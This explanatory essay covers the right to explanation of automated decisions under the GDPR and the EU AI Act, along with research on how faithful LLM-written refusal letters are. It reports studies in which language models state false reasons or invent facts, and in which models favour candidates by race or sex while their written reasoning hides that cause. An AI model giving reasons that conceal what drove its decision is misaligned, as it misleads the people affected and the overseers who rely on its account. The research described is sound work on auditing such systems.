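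Lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much the judgment demands. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) wrote that organisations must provide "detailed information on the data and formulas". That is hard to reconcile with the judgment, in which the Court rejected bare formulas and relied on official guidelines that do not necessarily require a company to disclose its full algorithm. The European consumer organisation BEUC also reads the judgment as demanding, arguing in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must be detailed enough for consumers to recognise a breach of their rights and decide whether to complain. This reading has better support in the judgment, since the Court tied the explanation to the right to contest the decision. But detail that would help a lawyer find a breach could make the explanation less concise, and the Court did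 not say how to resolve that conflict.

The Court also did not fully answer the Vienna court's worry that a company could give a false explanation. It held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference between the result it reported to CK and the one behind the refusal, but not that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. Checking it against other customers' scores would expose their personal data, a problem the Court dealt with together with trade secrets.

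### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because a member state cannot decide in advance a question that depends on the interests in each case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Under the GDPR's preamble, protecting secrets should not lead a company to withhold all information.

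This procedure puts the evidence before someone who can demand more. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can obtain all the information it needs for its tasks, both from the organisation responsible for the processing and from any contractor processing data for it. A lender's LLM vendor could therefore receive such a demand. But while the judgment leaves the authority to decide what the person may see, it doesn't specify how thoroughly the authority must test whether an explanation is true, or when a company has to approach the authority.

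Open weights would remove part of the dispute. EU law protects information as a trade secret only if it is not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with such information, so a lender could hardly claim secrecy for weights that anyone may download. It might still claim secrecy for its instructions to the model or for how it combines the model's output with other checks.

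### What a lender would have to tell the applicant

Suppose a lender in Vienna receives the loan application from the earlier example, gets the same reply from the same LLM, and sends the refusal without human review. The applicant asks for the logic involved.

If the model is open-weight, the lender could send her a link to the weights. The Court would almost certainly reject this, because it ruled out a complex formula as an explanation, and billions of weights are far more complex than any formula Dun & Bradstreet was likely to hold. A record of every multiplication would be the "detailed description of all the steps" that the Court also ruled out. The weights alone also would not show which of her data affected the decision.

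The Vienna expert's list would not help much either. The lender could supply the first item, the applicant's personal data, but most of the other items depend on a scorecard's points and intervals, which an LLM does not have.

The lender could instead copy the reasons in the model's reply. If those were not the actual reasons for the decision, the lender would be repeating Dun & Bradstreet's mistake. The mistake would also be harder to spot than in CK's case, where a very good score did not fit with a refusal.

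A better answer would draw on tests like those of the American bank. With the same invented results, the lender might write:

> A language model assessed your application, and no member of staff reviewed its answer. The model read your income, debt payments, time in your job, late payments and your note about a career break. The note and your debt payments counted most against you. Without the note, or with debt payments at 35% of your income instead of 41%, the model would have approved your application more often than not. Its answers vary, and it would approve the same application about one time in four.

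This explanation is short, identifies the data and shows how changing them would alter the result. The lender could produce it just by querying the model, and an authority could check it the same way if the vendor still offered the same version.

A court could still find fault with the letter. For an LLM, a counterfactual shows only how the odds would change, rather than the definite outcome it would show for a conventional scoring system, where a fixed rule links the data to the score. The letter also lists all the data the model received, but the model may not have "used" all of it. Time in the job, for example, had no clear effect in the tests. Two counterfactuals may also not amount to the "principles" of the decision. The lender could add the instructions it gave the model, which are at least readable, but it would need further tests to show that the model followed them.

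There is a good argument that the GDPR requires the lender to disclose the random draw, as the last sentence of the letter does, because the draw is part of the procedure the lender actually applied. A lender would want to omit that sentence more than any other, and it would give the applicant an obvious ground for contesting the refusal.

### The right to explanation in the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds a separate right to an explanation for some people whom the GDPR does not cover. Under *Article 86*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask for an explanation if an organisation based a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III covers areas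 such as employment, education and access to essential services, but Article 86 excludes one of its categories, critical infrastructure. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes that systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk.

The duty to explain falls on the "deployer", meaning whoever uses the system under its own authority, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In the loan example, the deployer is the lender, even if a vendor built the model. The lender must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Choosing an openly licensed model doesn't remove this duty, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones.

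Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a loan officer considers the model's recommendation before refusing a loan, the GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 can. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. According to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it is secondary to the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems.

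BEUC argues that *Dun & Bradstreet* also defines the explanation due under Article 86, because both laws concern a right to explanation and use the word "meaningful". The shared purpose makes this plausible, but the texts differ. Article 86 mentions the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not the system's logic. A lender might claim to comply by writing that the model recommended refusal, that an officer agreed, and that the main elements were debt and the career break. BEUC wants much more, including enough information to reveal biased data or a lack of human oversight. It has asked for official guidelines, which would be useful because the article specifies so little.

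### When Article 86 applies

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. These duties are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus neither amends it nor adds it to the list of exceptions. On the face of the text, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. A manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave the same date before the change.

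Even so, few people may be able to use the right in practice. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that no system legally has that status yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission consulted on draft classification guidelines until July 2026 and has until August 2027 to publish the final version.

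A transitional rule in Article 111 is a greater obstacle. Under the amended wording, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were in service before the postponed date only if the design of those systems changes significantly from that date onwards. "Operators" includes deployers, so a literal reading exempts any lender whose system is already running, and Article 86 would bind almost nobody until December 2027. A narrower reading is possible, because the preamble to the Omnibus describes this grace period mainly in terms of the provider's duties when it puts a system on the market. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply in any case.

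A lender that uses an LLM could lose the exemption sooner than one that uses a scorecard, since vendors replace their models often and a new model might well count as a significant change of design. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place, so someone in CK's position can demand an explanation now. The delay matters most to applicants whom a loan officer refuses after consulting a model, because they may have no other right to an explanation under these two laws.

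## Refusal letters written by a language model

A lender can leave the decision to a scoring model or a set of written rules and use an LLM only to write the letter to the refused applicant. The grounds for the refusal then exist outside the LLM, and anyone who has them can compare them with the letter. This makes faithfulness much easier to test than in the loan example, where the LLM itself output "decline".

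### How a score yields reasons

A scorecard's points show the lender where an applicant fell short. More accurate models, such as ensembles of hundreds of decision trees, have no points to read off. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe the standard response as building whatever model predicts best and then explaining it with a feature attribution method, usually SHAP or LIME. SHAP scores each factor by its Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it:

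$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ factors. The term $v(S)$ is the model's output when the factors in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values, such as those of someone the lender narrowly approved. The bracket is the change in output when factor $i$ switches from the reference value to the applicant's. The fraction weights these changes so that $\phi_i$ is their average over every order in which the factors could switch.

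Suppose a model gives the reference applicant a 0.70 probability of approval. High debt alone lowers it to 0.50, short tenure in the job alone lowers it to 0.60, and the two together lower it to 0.30. Two factors can switch in two orders:

| Order of switching | Effect of debt | Effect of tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then tenure | 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
| Tenure, then debt | 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 | 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 |
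| Average (Shapley value) | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The two values add up to −0.40, the whole gap between 0.70 and 0.30. Separately, the factors would account for only 0.30 of that gap. The other 0.10 arises because they occur together, and the Shapley value splits it equally. The values divide responsibility for the gap and can't be used to predict what a change would achieve. If this applicant reduced the debt to the reference level, the probability of approval would rise by 0.30, not 0.25.

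LIME instead submits many slightly altered copies of the application and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs. Pratama and Tseng ran LIME and SHAP on a model trained on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. Eight of the ten most important factors were the same under both methods, but their order differed, and LIME's first factor came eleventh under SHAP. So the lender's choice of method can change the principal reasons for a refusal before an LLM writes the letter.

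Their model also shows how an accurate attribution can mislead an applicant. A record of earlier default ranked sixteenth of seventeen inputs, because the lender's internal loan grade already reflected it. A letter based on these scores would name the grade and omit the default that had lowered it.

### Copying a list and writing a letter

A refused applicant can do little with a figure like −0.25, so lenders might want an LLM to turn the scores into prose. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, tested the simplest version of this task. They trained two models to predict default on 39,239 loans from the online lender LendingClub, each described by 24 factors, and ranked the factors by importance for 500 borrowers. They then gave the rankings to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked the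 LLMs to return them as a list. In 3,000 runs, the LLMs made one mistake, writing "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years" in a factor's name.

In a second test, the LLMs were not given the ranking. They saw the borrower's details, the predicted probability of default and the actual outcome, and had to name the four factors that mattered most. Picking four of the 24 factors at random would get 17% right on average. Without worked examples, the LLMs got 6% to 20% right for the simpler of the two models, a logistic regression, and 10% to 23% for the other, an ensemble of trees. With two worked examples, they got 18% to 52% right for the logistic regression and 20% to 38% for the ensemble. A lender that buys scores from a vendor without the attributions and asks an LLM to explain them would be in much the same position, and its letters would mostly give the wrong reasons.

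The near-perfect result on the first test is weak evidence of how well LLMs write refusal letters, though, because the test only required them to return names in order. They did not have to state whether a factor had raised or lowered the risk, or explain why it mattered, and other researchers have found errors in statements of this kind.

Pratama and Tseng gave an LLM an applicant's profile and the four strongest factors in the decision, each marked as raising or lowering risk. They told it to explain the decision in two or three sentences. In the case they examined, a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the scoring model put the probability of default at 94%. The LLM gave the applicant's age, income, housing and venture as the reasons for the refusal. According to the attributions, three of those four had lowered the risk.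 Age was not among the four factors in the prompt. The letter did not mention the size of the loan, which was by far the strongest factor and the easiest for a reader to understand.

This is one letter from Phi-2, a small 2023 model with 2.7 billion weights, so it doesn't establish a failure rate, as Pratama and Tseng acknowledge. They suspect that what the LLM had learned about credit in general overrode the evidence in the prompt. That may explain the error about the venture, which sounds risky, but not the one about the income, since most people would expect a high income to lower the risk. A simpler explanation that fits all three errors is that the LLM had to justify a "high risk" verdict and presented whatever it mentioned as a reason for it.

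### Plausible falsehoods

A larger study, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), found the same pattern. The researchers used four public datasets on German borrowers, Saudi employees, Portuguese pupils and American law students. For each dataset, they trained a model to make a decision, such as whether to grant credit or promotion, and took 100 people it had turned down. Five LLMs then wrote each person a letter. The prompt contained the person's details, the averages for accepted people and the three factors with the largest SHAP values, whether favourable or not. A sixth LLM extracted the claims from each letter, and the researchers compared them with the prompt. They checked the extraction by hand for 100 letters and found no mistakes in 94.

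| LLM | Applicant's values correct | Direction of effect correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the errors about direction, the LLM presented something in the applicant's favour as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods, because they sound reasonable but contradict the attribution. In the German data, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. The two small models, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o mini, misdescribed more than half of all favourable factors in this way, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

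Some letters contained invented facts. For a third of the pupils, all three factors in the prompt were favourable, so the LLM had to explain a bad result using only favourable factors. Two of the models presented strengths as risks, and pupils who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini also replaced some employees' details with the most common value among accepted employees and based its explanation on the replacement. It told people who had received outside job offers that they had few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role.

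The prompt is partly at fault. A lender could pass the LLM only the factors that counted against the applicant, so that it has no others to reinterpret. But the LLM might still use other details from the applicant's profile.

These errors fell unevenly on different groups, even when the LLM did not use group membership. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience helped every employee who had it, but GPT-4o mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. Women were twice as likely as men to have experience in that range. As a result, GPT-4o mini correctly identified whether the most important factor helped or hurt for 37% of women and 70% of men. When the researchers relabelled young employees as older and changed nothing else, accuracy only fell from 34% to 32%, so the cause was the employees' other details rather than their age.

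Other differences did come from the label. The decision models never used race, sex, age or health, and the prompt stated this. When the prompt included the applicant's race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38% of non-white law school applicants that race and gender had played no part, compared with 12% of white applicants. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced the figure to 10%. The assurance took up space in a letter limited to 250 words. Non-white applicants' letters covered 15% of the less important factors when race was in the prompt and 28% when it was not. GPT-4o mini falsely told some pupils in poor health that their health had affected the result.

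Removing such labels from the prompt mostly stopped the differences they caused. It did not reduce plausible falsehoods, and GPT-4o mini invented more details about women and younger employees without the labels than with them. With the labels removed, only the two most expensive models showed no significant differences between groups, but 100 people per dataset are too few to rule out small differences.

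A lender that wants to keep applicants' data on its own servers would need a model whose weights it can run itself, but the smaller models suited to this wrote the less faithful letters. Access to the model's weights does not make up for this, because the lender can already check the letters against the attributions.

Pratama and Tseng propose checking automatically that every factor in the letter comes from the list in the prompt, that each has the right direction, and that the strongest appears. If a letter fails, the lender sends a fixed template instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model in the table, got the direction wrong for 1.4% of factors. With three factors to a letter, as many as one letter in 24 could contain such an error, so the checks are worth having even with that model. An American lender might reasonably start with the template, since its notice doesn't have to explain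 how or why a factor counted, and most of the errors occur in those explanations. Prose is more useful to someone like the Austrian customer, whose explanation must be intelligible as well as accurate. Either way, the checks can't catch errors in the attributions, because they only compare the letter with them.

### A true reason that leaves a family refused

Written rules avoid that problem, because a program can apply them exactly and find every reason for a refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The rules of the Department of Housing and Urban Development bar families with net assets above $100,000 and, separately, families that own a home suitable to live in. Both rules exclude this family. An open-weight LLM, Gemma 4 12B, explained that the assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. If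 the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

Nothing in the letter is false, and it would pass a faithfulness test that checks only whether the stated reason is real. But it fails a test that Arunkumar calls recourse validity. An explanation passes this test if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision on the same request. A letter therefore can't pass merely because a student could have applied for a different grant.

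The test has an exact form. Call a set of facts a reason if it is enough by itself for a refusal and would not be enough with any fact removed. A reason can consist of several facts, as when a food assistance rule excludes people who are studying at least half-time and have no exemption. Let $\Delta$ be the facts that the letter cites, apart from those that define what the person is applying for. Then

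$$\text{the letter gives recourse} \iff \Delta \cap R \neq \varnothing \text{ for every reason } R$$

The letter must cite at least one fact from every reason. If it cites no fact from a reason, the facts in that reason stay as they are and produce another refusal. A letter citing a single reason therefore works only if that reason shares a fact with each of the others. The family's two reasons, assets and property, have no fact in common, so a letter citing only one of them is not sufficient.

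Suppose instead that a lender had one rule against high debt with short tenure and another against high debt with late payments. A letter that cited the first rule in full would give the applicant recourse, because neither rule would apply once the debt was lowered. The invented loan was easier still, because either removing the career-break note or reducing the debt was enough alone to make approval more likely than not.

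Arunkumar turned seven real rule systems into programs. Three covered food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States, and four controlled access to computer systems. In six of the seven, no single reason was enough in at least 95% of the refusals that had several reasons. The exception was a set of access rules whose reasons all shared a fact about the user's role.

Twenty LLMs then explained refusals from these systems, with the rules and the decision in the prompt. On refusals that had several reasons, the share of letters giving recourse ranged from 23% for Gemma 3 12B to 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The five commercial models all reached at least 92%. But among all letters that stated at least one reason completely and correctly, 37% would have left the person refused. The results also worsened as the number of independent reasons grew:

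| Reasons for the refusal | 11 small open-weight models | The same, told to name every rule | Four open-weight models with reasoning on | Five commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

The last row comes from only 34 refusals, but the decline is steady in every column. The standard prompt also made the task harder than necessary by requiring two to four sentences for an audit log. When Arunkumar asked for a letter of any length to the applicant, nine of the 11 small models did better.

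Arunkumar tried asking three small models to tell the applicant exactly what would have to change, but this made almost no difference. Telling models to name every rule behind the refusal worked much better, raising the results of 14 open-weight models by 14 to 61 percentage points. Letting a model reason before it answered also helped. Two models that reasoned first and were told to name every rule gave recourse in 97% to 98% of cases with several reasons. The three small models averaged 95% when the prompt included every reason, as computed by the program.

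How well an LLM can check finished letters depends on the question it is asked. Arunkumar had three LLMs rate letters from one to five and measured how often a letter that gave recourse outscored one that did not, where 50% is chance. GPT-6 Luna scored 62% when asked whether the stated reasons were true, and 97% when asked whether changing those facts would get the request approved. Qwen 3.8 27B improved only from 56% to 67%, so an agency would need to test any LLM before relying on it for this check.

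Even these figures are optimistic, because a letter passes the recourse test if some change to the facts it cites would lead to approval, whether or not the letter identifies that change. Arunkumar also extracted the specific changes proposed in letters to applicants and ran the rules with those changes made. Across 13 models, the advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of letters, although 37% to 95% of them passed the recourse test. Sometimes nothing the applicant does could lead to approval. In the three benefit systems, when a refusal had several reasons, facts that the applicant cannot change, such as citizenship, were enough to block approval in 45% to 86% of possible cases. That range weights every combination of facts equally, so it isn't the share of real applicants affected. The study did not measure whether LLM-written letters include this information.

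An agency that owns its rules can avoid most of these failures. It can compute the reasons with a program, require the letter to include all of them, and check any advice by running the program again before sending it. This requires access to the rules. When Arunkumar removed the rules from the prompt, the best open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, fell from 97% to 58% overall and from 100% to 15% on public housing. This matches Geng and colleagues' finding that LLMs are bad at guessing a scoring model they don't have access to.

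### When the language model makes the decision

If the LLM itself refuses the applicant, there is no separate list of reasons to check the letter against, so the lender has to work out attributions for the LLM. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that current explanation methods can't do this well enough to meet financial regulators' requirements. They call for either fundamental advances or limits on deployment.

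Part of their case is that exact Shapley values take too much computation for an LLM. They require the model's output for every combination of present and absent factors, and the number of combinations doubles with each factor. If each token counts as a factor, an application of 200 tokens has $2^{200}$ combinations, or about $10^{60}$, which is more than any computer could run through an LLM. Decision trees allow a shortcut, but it relies on their tree structure, which an LLM lacks.

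The calculation is correct for scoring every token, but a refusal letter needs scores only for income, debt, tenure, late payments and the career-break note. Five factors have $2^5 = 32$ combinations. At 400 queries per combination, as in the American bank's tests, computing exact scores for the five factors would take 12,800 queries. If the bank could read the exact probability of "decline", it would take 32 runs. Banks already group inputs this way for conventional models. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a procedure by researchers at Wells Fargo that combines related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into one factor and computes a Shapley value for each factor.

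Sampling is the other way to reduce the number of queries. The bank draws 1,000 random orders of the factors instead of trying every combination. For each order, it starts from the reference application, switches the factors one at a time to the applicant's values and queries the model once at every step. That takes six queries per order, or 6,000 in all. Each factor's score is the average of 1,000 differences, and chance can move it by at most about six percentage points either way, about the same margin as in the bank's earlier table. Pratama and Tseng likewise sampled combinations of their 17 inputs rather than trying all 131,072.

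Sampling alone would not produce useful scores for individual tokens. A thousand orders of 200 tokens would take about 200,000 queries, which is possible though expensive, and the effect of most tokens would probably still be smaller than the margin of error. Useful scores therefore depend mainly on grouping tokens into factors. But the bank decides what counts as a factor, and anything it leaves out, such as spelling mistakes or the applicant's name, receives no score even if it affected the model's output. Grouping also suits a form with five fields much better than a long personal statement, which has no obvious parts.

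So the amount of computation required rules out exact scores for tokens, but not Shapley values for LLMs in general. These estimates show only that a bank could compute the scores, not that the scores would be faithful. Guo and colleagues also raise objections that reducing the computation doesn't answer, including that LIME's rankings vary substantially when an analyst repeats it on the same input, and that an LLM's own reasoning often omits what influenced its output.

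### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

Once the bank has a set of scores, it must still decide whether they are faithful, and the standard measures of faithfulness can conflict. Under the deletion checks described earlier, an explanation does well on comprehensiveness if the model's support for its verdict falls a lot when the named factors are removed, and on sufficiency if that support falls only a little when nothing but those factors is kept. A third measure, infidelity, checks how closely the scores predict the change in output when an analyst alters the input. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

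Suppose the LLM outputs "decline" with 80% probability for an applicant with high debt, a career break and late payments, and the bank can name only one of these factors.

| Reason named | "Decline" with that factor removed | "Decline" with only that factor kept |
|---|---|---|
| Career break | 50% | 30% |
| Debt | 70% | 50% |

Removing the career break lowers the probability of refusal by 30 points and removing the debt lowers it by 10, so the career break is the better reason to name when judged by comprehensiveness. Keeping only the debt preserves more of that probability than keeping only the career break, so the debt is the better reason when judged by sufficiency. Both measurements are correct, and they differ because the career break matters mostly in combination with the late payments, while the debt counts against the applicant by itself.

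Shanklin and colleagues argue that it is not enough to require that an explanation be faithful, meaning accurate about the model. If a letter gives "debt" as the reason for a refusal, it could mean that the refusal depended on the debt or that the debt was enough to cause it. Each measure of faithfulness tests one of these claims. More careful measurement will not settle which meaning is right, because that depends on what the explanation is for.

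They apply this to the Wells Fargo procedure, which reports the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley value gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a letter with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the record of credit use were mistaken, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

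Changing one factor at a time, as the American bank did, would find both of those factors. It fails in the opposite situation, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the test shows no effect from either. This was the situation of the family that was denied public housing, and testing its assets and its home separately would have suggested that neither mattered.

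The choice of reference applicant also affects the scores. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated their method with a strong applicant, at a favourable 75th percentile on every input. Shanklin and colleagues think a reference close to the approval threshold suits an adverse action notice better, because the letter should explain where people fell short of approval, and one of the regulator's example methods uses such a comparison. On combined effects, they find arguments on both sides and no rule that decides between them. Their argument is conceptual and they ran no tests on LLMs, but it applies wherever a letter relies on an LLM's attributions.

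This leaves a lender with considerable freedom. If it picks the measure after seeing the candidate reasons, it can send the more innocuous letter and truthfully report that the explanation passed a faithfulness test. An examiner could limit that freedom by requiring the lender to choose its measure and reference applicant, and record why, before it refuses anyone.

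## A language model that screens applicants

When an LLM decides which applicants to accept, an employer can check whether its stated reasons leave something out by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the decision changes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran this check on job applications, then edited the models' activations to test what had caused the differences in decisions.

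### The same CV under different names

Karvonen and Marks gave each model up to 120 real CVs from information technology workers and asked whether to interview the candidate. Each CV appeared in several versions that differed only in the name and pronouns, which signalled a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. The shortest was a reminder of the law, and another forbade favouring disadvantaged groups as well as penalising them.

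They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open-weight ones (Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 in two sizes, and Mistral Small 24B). In a simple prompt without details of the employer, the instructions seemed to work. The interview rates of Black and white candidates differed by less than two percentage points on average in every model. Earlier studies that used similar prompts had concluded that such instructions were enough.

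Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details, the three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6.6 to 8.9 points and women by 2.6 to 6.1 points. Mistral's race gap grew from 1.9 to 11.6 points, and it ranged from 4 to 15 points depending on the wording of the instruction. The gap was 13 points with the longest instruction, which included an explanation that favouring either group only replaces one bias with another.

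Wherever clear gaps appeared, they favoured Black and female candidates. The gaps stayed about as large when the researchers deleted passages praising diversity from the Meta careers-page text, so those passages do not seem to explain them. The gaps also appeared when the researchers used the details of another company, Palantir, hiring in Texas. The study does not establish why the models favour these candidates.

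Removing names from the CVs would not solve the problem. In another test, the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised CVs. Mistral and the smaller Gemma 3 favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white, by 7.6 points. A college can signal prestige or region as well as race, so this test alone does not prove that race was the cause.

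### What the models wrote about their decisions

The commercial models showed smaller race gaps, below 4 points on average, when told to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. The gaps widened again, to 5 to 8 points, when the models were also told to accept only candidates in the top 10%. (For these tests Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4, which rejected nearly everyone under the stricter standard.) Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a justification.

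They then looked at Claude Sonnet 4 with its trained reasoning switched on, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 CVs, its decision changed when the name changed, and it never gave the candidate's race or sex as a factor in its reasoning. One of these CVs described a long military career in IT. The model described the skills as transferable and recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, but concluded that the same background might not put the candidate in the top tier when the name was Todd Baker. It criticised the CV's format both times.

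A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to object. Some of the 63 changes were probably due to chance, since far fewer would be enough to produce a gap of 10 or 11 points on about 120 CVs. Where race made no difference to the decision, reasoning that omits it is not unfaithful. But chance does not explain the overall gap, and none of the reasoning disclosed its cause.

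### Removing race and sex from the activations

Besides instructing the model not to use race, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race from its activations so that the model could not use it. Their method relies on the earlier observation that LLMs often represent a concept as a direction in activation space. If a model's activations at one layer are a list of 4,000 numbers, that list is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and moving the point in a certain direction makes the model process the text more as if it were about, for example, a woman.

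The first step is to find that line. The researchers ran the model on short, artificial scenarios that differed in the race or sex of the person described. At each layer they averaged the activations for each group, giving $\mathbf{r}_+$ and $\mathbf{r}_-$. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that numbers that always vary widely would not dominate. Scaling the result to length one gives the direction $\mathbf{u}$:

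$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{\tilde{\mathbf{d}}}{\lVert \tilde{\mathbf{d}} \rVert}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{d}} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_+ - \mathbf{r}_-}{\sigma}$$

The next step is to choose a neutral value. An activation's component along $\mathbf{u}$ is the number obtained by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, written $\langle \cdot , \cdot \rangle$. The neutral value $b$ is halfway between the two group averages:

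$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\langle \mathbf{r}_+, \mathbf{u}\rangle + \langle \mathbf{r}_-, \mathbf{u}\rangle\bigr)$$

Finally, while the model processes a CV, the software replaces each activation $\mathbf{v}$ with an edited one:

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \sum_{k \in \{\text{race, sex}\}} \bigl(\langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u}_k\rangle - b_k\bigr)\,\mathbf{u}_k$$

Suppose there were only two dimensions and one attribute, with $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the group averages along $\mathbf{u}$ are 5 and 1, their midpoint is $b = 3$. An activation of $(7, 1)$ has a component of $0.6 \times 7 + 0.8 \times 1 = 5$, which is typical of the first group. The edit subtracts $2\mathbf{u}$ and leaves $(5.8, -0.6)$, whose component is 3. The part of the activation at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$ stays the same. The software makes this edit at every layer and for every token. Karvonen and Marks used the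 midpoint because setting the component to zero damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

The table shows gaps in percentage points, averaged across the four instructions. Positive numbers mean a gap in favour of Black candidates or women, and negative numbers mean a gap in favour of white candidates or men.

| Model | Race gap, simple prompt | Race gap, Meta's details | Race gap after the edit | Sex gap, Meta's details | Sex gap after the edit |
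|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 |

The edit also shrank the gaps between colleges, although the researchers had derived the directions from scenarios unrelated to these colleges. This supports their view that the models had inferred race from the college.

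The averages make the remaining gaps look smaller than they were, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. In Gemma 3 12B, the sex gap after the edit was 5.4 points in favour of women under one instruction and 3.2 points in favour of men under another. An employer uses one prompt, so it would need to measure the gap for that prompt.

### What the edit shows about a refusal

A difference in interview rates between names shows that something about the names affects the outcome, but not what. Neutralising the race and sex directions mostly removes the gap, so information the models represented along those directions helped cause it. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this.

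The edit may have done more than remove race and sex. Gemma 3 12B accepted 54% of candidates before the edit and 67% after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't be the whole explanation here. Before the edit, the model accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates. Afterwards it accepted about 67% of both groups, so even the favoured group's rate rose. The edit evidently also made the model more likely to accept candidates in general. It reduced the model's general ability too. Gemma 3 12B scored 3.7 points lower on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, though two of the other models lost less than half a point.

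The edited model's leniency makes a single refusal harder to explain. If the model rejects a candidate but accepts the same candidate after the edit, the candidate may have lost out because of race or sex, or may simply have benefited from the leniency. If the edited model also rejects the candidate, race and sex were probably not decisive, but the employer still doesn't know what was. The method tests one suspected cause at a time and cannot produce a list of principal reasons.

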